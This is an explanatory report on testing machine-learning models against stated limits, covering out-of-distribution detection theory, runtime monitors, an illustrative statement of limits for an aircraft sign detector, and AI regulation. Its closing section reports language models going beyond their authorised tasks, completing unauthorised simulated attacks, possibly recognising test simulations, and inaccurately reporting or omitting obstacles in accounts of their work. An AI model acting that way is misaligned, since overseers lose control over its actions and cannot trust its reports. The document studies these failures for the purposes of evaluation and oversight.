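*GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector and any set of familiar inputs, there is a kind of unfamiliar input on which the detector does no better than guessing. This is because every detector flags some region of the possible inputs, and the unfamiliar inputs may lie outside it. If a detector flags dark images, for example, it will miss unfamiliar objects that appear only in bright images.

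Limiting the set of possibilities doesn't guarantee that a developer can find a good detector. Researchers call detection learnable if an algorithm trained only on familiar examples can get as close as desired to the best possible detector, given enough examples. Fang and colleagues proved that detection isn't learnable in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, and that it sometimes isn't learnable even when they don't. They conclude that developers shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

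Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, worked out which further assumptions help:

| Assumption | Learnable? | Can the developer know the number of examples needed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap | Not in general | No |
| There is a gap of at least a known size between them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
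| They don't overlap, and one of the two distributions has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They don't overlap, and the familiar inputs have a density and fill a convex region | Yes | No |

The easiest case to understand is one with a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the gap is at least 1 unit wide, no input within 1 unit of a training example is unfamiliar. The detector accepts every input within that distance and flags the rest, so it never accepts an unfamiliar one. Its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the familiar region.

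Filling that region can take an enormous amount of data. If the region is ten times as wide as the gap in every direction, filling it takes very roughly ten examples with one parameter, 100 with two and 10 billion with ten. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest detectors do better in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, but a developer can't assume the next unfamiliar input will have them.

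A bounded ODD narrows the detector's task. The impossibility proofs place no limits on the unfamiliar inputs, but a detector on a taxiing aircraft only has to handle images that a working camera could record there, which would never include a chest X-ray. The task is still difficult because a new sign at a familiar airport may look much like an old one.

*Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) turns the operational design domain (ODD) into a requirement that developers can test. Everything the detector accepts should lie inside the ODD, and the model's error rate on accepted inputs should be below the permitted limit. If the ODD excludes snow, the developer can run the detector on snow images and count how many it accepts. If it accepts none of 300 independent images, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its acceptance rate for such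 images at about 1%.

Such a detector is unsuitable for checking some limits. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a car that may drive only in Munich, since a detector is unlikely to distinguish its streets from those of other German cities. A satellite position would show whether the car is in Munich.

### What happens after a handover

Handing control to the driver takes time. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a self-driving car on a highway can't pause its perception while the images are unfamiliar. If the driver needs eight seconds to look up, understand the situation and take control, a car at 120 km/h will travel 267 metres in that time. The system must be able to drive safely for that distance, or slow down and stop without help.

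An earlier warning gives the driver more time. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes monitors that use a sequence of observations to predict whether a system is about to leave its ODD. Such a monitor could warn the driver early about fog that thickens gradually, but not about a camera that suddenly fails.

Handovers also create work. The hourly test of the sepsis model near Boston produced 24 false alerts for every true one. At that rate, a nurse who spent five minutes on each alert would need more than two hours to find one true case. Developers can set a limit on the workload and then find the best threshold within it. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an existing method of this kind, which minimises the cost of errors while keeping the share of rejected cases below a given value.

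A stricter threshold can increase the total number of mistakes. In the earlier table, a threshold of 90% leaves 56 mistakes by the model and 300 images for a person to label. If that person gets 2% of them wrong, the total is 62 mistakes. A threshold of 98% leaves 12 mistakes by the model and 600 images for the person. If the extra work raises the person's error rate to 10%, the total is 72.

People may also accept a computer's suggestion without checking it, a tendency called automation bias. Suppose the model passes 200 cases to a reviewer and shows its best guess for each, and 60 of the guesses are wrong. A reviewer who judges every case independently, with a 10% error rate, makes 20 mistakes. A reviewer who accepts the guess in a random half of the cases and judges the rest independently makes about 40. Before deployment, the developer can measure this effect by giving some reviewers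 the guesses and others only the images, then comparing their error rates. If the reviewers who see the guesses do worse, the system should hide each guess until the reviewer has entered an answer.

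## Recording the limits and deciding whether to deploy

After testing, the developer knows how often the model fails in each tested condition and which conditions nobody has tested. The people who decide whether to use the model, such as an airline's safety managers or an official assessor, usually took no part in the testing, so they depend on a statement of limits. This short document states where the model works, how often it fails there and when it has to stay off.

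### A statement of limits for the sign detector

The figures in this example are invented. The No Entry sign detector may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000 approaches. The airline applies that limit separately to each condition, such as rain or low sun, because these conditions are far more common at some airports than at others.

| Condition | Missed signs / approaches | Missed per 10,000 (90% interval) | Result |
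|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day, up to 30 knots | 5 / 60,000 | 0.8 (0.3–1.8) | Within the limit |
| Rainy day, up to 20 knots | 2 / 20,000 | 1.0 (0.2–3.1) | Undecided |
| Low sun ahead | 9 / 1,500 | 60 (31–105) | Fails |
| Night or snow | 0 / 0 | Unknown | Untested |

A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of error at each end, so its upper end is the same 95% upper bound that the rule of three gives for a test without misses. The rest of the statement explains how to read these results and how to use the system:

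| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Detector version 2.3 with one named type of camera; six detections in 12 images confirm a sign |
| Definition of a miss | No warning by the last point at which the crew could react and stop before the sign |
| Origin of the data | Approaches at 14 named airports, January 2025 to March 2026; no training data from these airports |
| Withholding rule | The system turns itself off at night, in snow, with low sun ahead or after a camera fault, and tells the crew |
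| Known gaps | Nobody has measured false warnings |
| Expiry | 31 March 2028, or earlier if the model, the camera or the design of the signs changes |

The list of airports lets an airline judge whether the airports it uses are similar. If all 14 are in southern Europe, a Norwegian airline has a reason to ask for a local test. The entry on false warnings records a gap in the evidence, so the airline can demand the missing test before crews start to ignore the system. The expiry date covers changes that nobody reports to the developer, such as new airport markings.

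A less useful statement might read: "The detector achieves 99.2% accuracy on a large and diverse dataset. Performance may vary in adverse conditions, and crews should remain attentive." The airline can't tell whether the 99.2% refers to images or to approaches. Missing the sign in 0.8% of single images would be well within the 10% allowed, but missing it in 0.8% of approaches would mean 80 misses in 10,000, forty times the limit. The warning about adverse conditions also doesn't help a captain decide whether to turn the system off in rain.

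### Comparing the upper bound with the limit

The estimate for rainy days is half the permitted rate, but the evidence is too weak to justify approving the detector for rain. A detector that misses 3 signs in 10,000 would have about a 6% chance of missing two or fewer in 20,000 approaches. The airline should therefore compare the upper bound, 3.1 misses per 10,000 approaches, with the limit of 2 per 10,000.

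Comparing the estimate with the limit would give developers a reason to test too little. Suppose a detector's true miss rate is 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit. In a test of 5,000 approaches, it has a 41% chance of missing at most one sign, which would put the estimate at or below the limit. In a test of 60,000 approaches, the chance of such an estimate is below 1%. If the airline instead compares the upper bound with the limit, no detector can pass the 5,000-approach test, because even a result without misses gives an upper bound of 6 in 10,000.

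The airline can approve the detector for dry days now, since the whole interval is below the limit. It can narrow the permitted conditions to exclude low sun. Software can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and heading, so the system can turn itself off without analyzing the image. This has little effect where low sun is rare, but at the northern airport from the first section, crews would lose the warning on 18% of approaches.

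For rain, the developer can run a new, larger test and set the number of approaches and the maximum number of misses in advance, for example 52,600 rainy approaches with at most five misses.

Another option is a safeguard, such as a warning based on satellite position and a map of the airport's signs. If the map catches at least 90% of the signs that the camera misses, the upper bound for rain drops from 3.1 to 0.3 in 10,000. In low sun it drops from 105 to about 10 in 10,000, which is still five times the limit. The 90% is hard to verify because the camera missed only two signs in rain, too few to estimate a rate. The developer can instead measure how often the map fails across all approaches and argue that rain doesn't affect the map. That argument fails for temporary signs that nobody has added to the map.

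The airline should refuse the detector if too few conditions remain to justify the cost and the extra training. An airline that flies mostly at night would gain almost nothing from a system that works only by day.

All these options compare the model with a fixed limit, but it can also be compared with the people or older software already doing the task. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, tells projects to consider the existing performance targets and suggests that a new system may have to be "Globally At Least Equivalent". An overall comparison can hide a loss in one condition. Suppose human observers miss 2% of vehicles by day and by night, while a model misses 1% by day and 6% at night. If 90% of the work is by day, the model's overall rate is 1.5%, better than the observers', but a unit that works at night would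 miss three times as many vehicles with the model.

### Running the model without acting on its outputs

Before crews see any warnings, the airline can run the detector silently during normal taxiing. The detector processes live images and records when it would have warned the crew. Staff later compare the record with a survey of the airport's signs and watch the video wherever the two disagree. Tuttle and colleagues ran a silent trial of this kind on Epic's sepsis model near Boston.

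A silent trial tests the real cameras, with their dirt, vibration and faults, in each condition as often as it naturally occurs. It also shows how many warnings crews would have received and how often the system would have turned itself off. However, it takes time. An airline with 50 aircraft, each making four flights a day and approaching two signs per flight, would record 400 approaches a day and reach 15,000 in 38 days. If 20% of the approaches are in rain, the new test, which needs 52,600 rainy approaches, would take almost two years, so several airlines would have to share their data.

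The trial can't show how crews react to a warning, or whether they pay less attention to signs once they have the system. To find out, the airline needs a second stage in which a few trained crews see the warnings. For a model that controls a vehicle, a silent trial has the same weakness as a test on recordings, because the model's decisions don't affect what the camera records next.

### Changes that require new tests

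Test results apply to one version of the system in stated conditions. A change to either can invalidate some of them, and a developer who lists the likely changes in advance avoids arguing about each one later:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model, even on the same data | Everything, including the stress tests |
| Five detections confirm a sign instead of six | Missed signs and false warnings on whole approaches |
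| The airline fits a different camera | Image quality in each condition, then the rate of missed signs |
| The airline starts flying to a new airport | The design of the signs and the frequency of each condition; the model too, if either differs |
| Aircraft taxi faster | The time left to recognise a sign, then whole approaches at the new speed |

Retraining is the most demanding case because two copies of a model can score equally on ordinary test data but fail in different conditions from each other. A company that builds a product on someone else's language model has the same problem when the provider updates the model. The company should stay on a fixed version if the provider allows it, and keep a private set of test questions to run before accepting an update.

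Ministry of Defence policy requires a new ethical risk assessment whenever a material change to a project affects its overall risk. It also requires projects to involve users in testing a retrained system, and directs projects to halt a system safely if the risk becomes unacceptable.

US law lets manufacturers of medical devices agree some changes with the regulator before making them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained the procedure in its 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, how it will make and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow retraining for a new brand of scanner if the upper bound of the error rate on 1,000 new scans stays below 5%.

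### What official texts require

The sign detector's numerical limit came from ordinary aviation safety rules. Texts written specifically for AI vary in how binding they are, and they rarely set such numerical limits.

The EU's AI Act is in force, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act excludes military systems and applies to aircraft mainly through aviation law. EASA therefore published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications that respond to the Act's requirements.

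Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes NPA 2025-07 as the first of two steps. The second, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each field of aviation. EASA's September 2026 conference paper summarising its approach lists NPA 2025-07 but no second proposal. It also lists a proposed third issue of EASA's concept paper, which the agency had put out for comment. The proposed issue extends the guidance to more types of AI and to operations where no human user may be present.

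| Text | Status | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Law, not yet applicable | Data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Law, not yet applicable | Instructions that declare the accuracy, how the developer measured it, and known circumstances that could change it |
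| EASA, NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Specifications that respond to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems |
| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 | Compulsory internal policy | A defined operating context, performance targets for it, and evidence that the system meets them |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory's advice to the US Department of Defense | Guidance | Test sets that reflect the range of conditions and how likely each is |
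| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | Draft recommendations | Data that represent the intended patients, and results with confidence intervals and for subgroups |

The AI Act doesn't specify how closely a dataset must match the conditions of use to count as "sufficiently representative", and EASA's concept paper doesn't specify how close the match must be either. Under Article 10, an assessor could therefore accept or reject the earlier dataset, which had too few night images and understated the error rate by 2.7 percentage points.

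Articles 13 and 15 would rule out the uninformative statement about the sign detector because it doesn't name the circumstances that reduce accuracy. But they set no minimum accuracy and don't explicitly require a confidence interval or the number of test cases. A developer could declare 99.2% accuracy after one mistake in 125 cases, even though the upper bound on the error rate is about 3.7%. The FDA draft is more useful here because it calls for a confidence interval.

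The British policy comes closest to requiring the comparison with an upper bound. Developers must demonstrate that a system meets its performance targets, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure, though the policy leaves both the targets and the confidence level to each project. They must also define and demonstrate how the system responds to inputs outside its intended design. The cover note calls the policy an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Project teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will.

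The seniority of the official who must approve a British project depends on its residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. For the sign detector, an approver would assume that the system always turns itself off in low sun. If it fails to turn off in one low-sun approach out of ten, a tenth of the misses in low sun will remain. At the rate in the invented statement, that would be 6 missed signs in 10,000 low-sun approaches, three times the limit. The approver should therefore also ask for test results for the safeguards.

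### How much developers disclose

Public documents often lack even the basic entries of a statement of limits. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of 691 devices. Of these, 46.7% did not report the study design, 53.3% omitted the training sample size, and 95.5% had no demographic information about the patients. Only about a quarter gave the sensitivity, the share of ill patients the device detects.

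The FDA may have received more information than the manufacturers published, so these gaps don't prove that the tests weren't done. But they prevent a hospital from checking whether its patients resemble those in the study. Many devices in the sample were also cleared before the FDA's recent guidance on AI, so newer summaries may be better.

Developers of large language models publish long reports on their tests, but outsiders still lack much of the information they need. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored companies on how much they disclose about their models' data, development and use. The average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though changes to the questions may explain some of the fall.

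### OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the language model GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned release because of the company's own test results. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

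The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that, according to Jain, it is hard to keep an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles. This trade-off resembles choosing a threshold for withholding outputs. An agent that asks permission more often completes fewer tasks on its own, but has fewer opportunities to do something its user would have forbidden.

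OpenAI disclosed the kinds of failure it had found and its next steps, and said the model was worse than its predecessor. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company planned to look for the cause, keep the underlying base model for later versions and reward the correct behaviour in further training. The press reports don't give the failure rates, the number of tests or the results that would have been good enough for release.

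OpenAI probably has such figures for GPT-6.1 Astra, since its test report on the previous model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), has sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users. The recent updates on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page include a report for GPT-6.1 Terra but none for GPT-6.1 Astra.

Some coverage of the decision quoted figures that belong to the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which the model could carry out a supply-chain attack, meaning that it plants harmful code in software that others will install. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the company describes its own test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. The two tests rank the same pair of models in opposite orders:

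| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the model goes beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: the model completes an unauthorised attack in a simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

AISI ran its test without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the models may have behaved differently because they recognised the simulation. Even so, anyone who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that GPT-6 Astra had stopped exceeding its permissions. OpenAI's announcement also gives the 0% rate without the number of trials. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the true rate would be about 1% after 300 trials and 10% after 30.

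Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. The company had paused training of its most capable models after a series of security incidents, and resumed it only after cutting off the models' internet access. It also limited which users could have fewer restrictions on cybersecurity requests. The release therefore combined a safeguard with narrower conditions of use.

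OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Inaccurate reporting was one of the two faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may report much more accurately than GPT-6.1 Astra, or OpenAI may have accepted a higher failure rate. Outsiders can't tell which without the results for GPT-6.1 Astra and the level OpenAI required.
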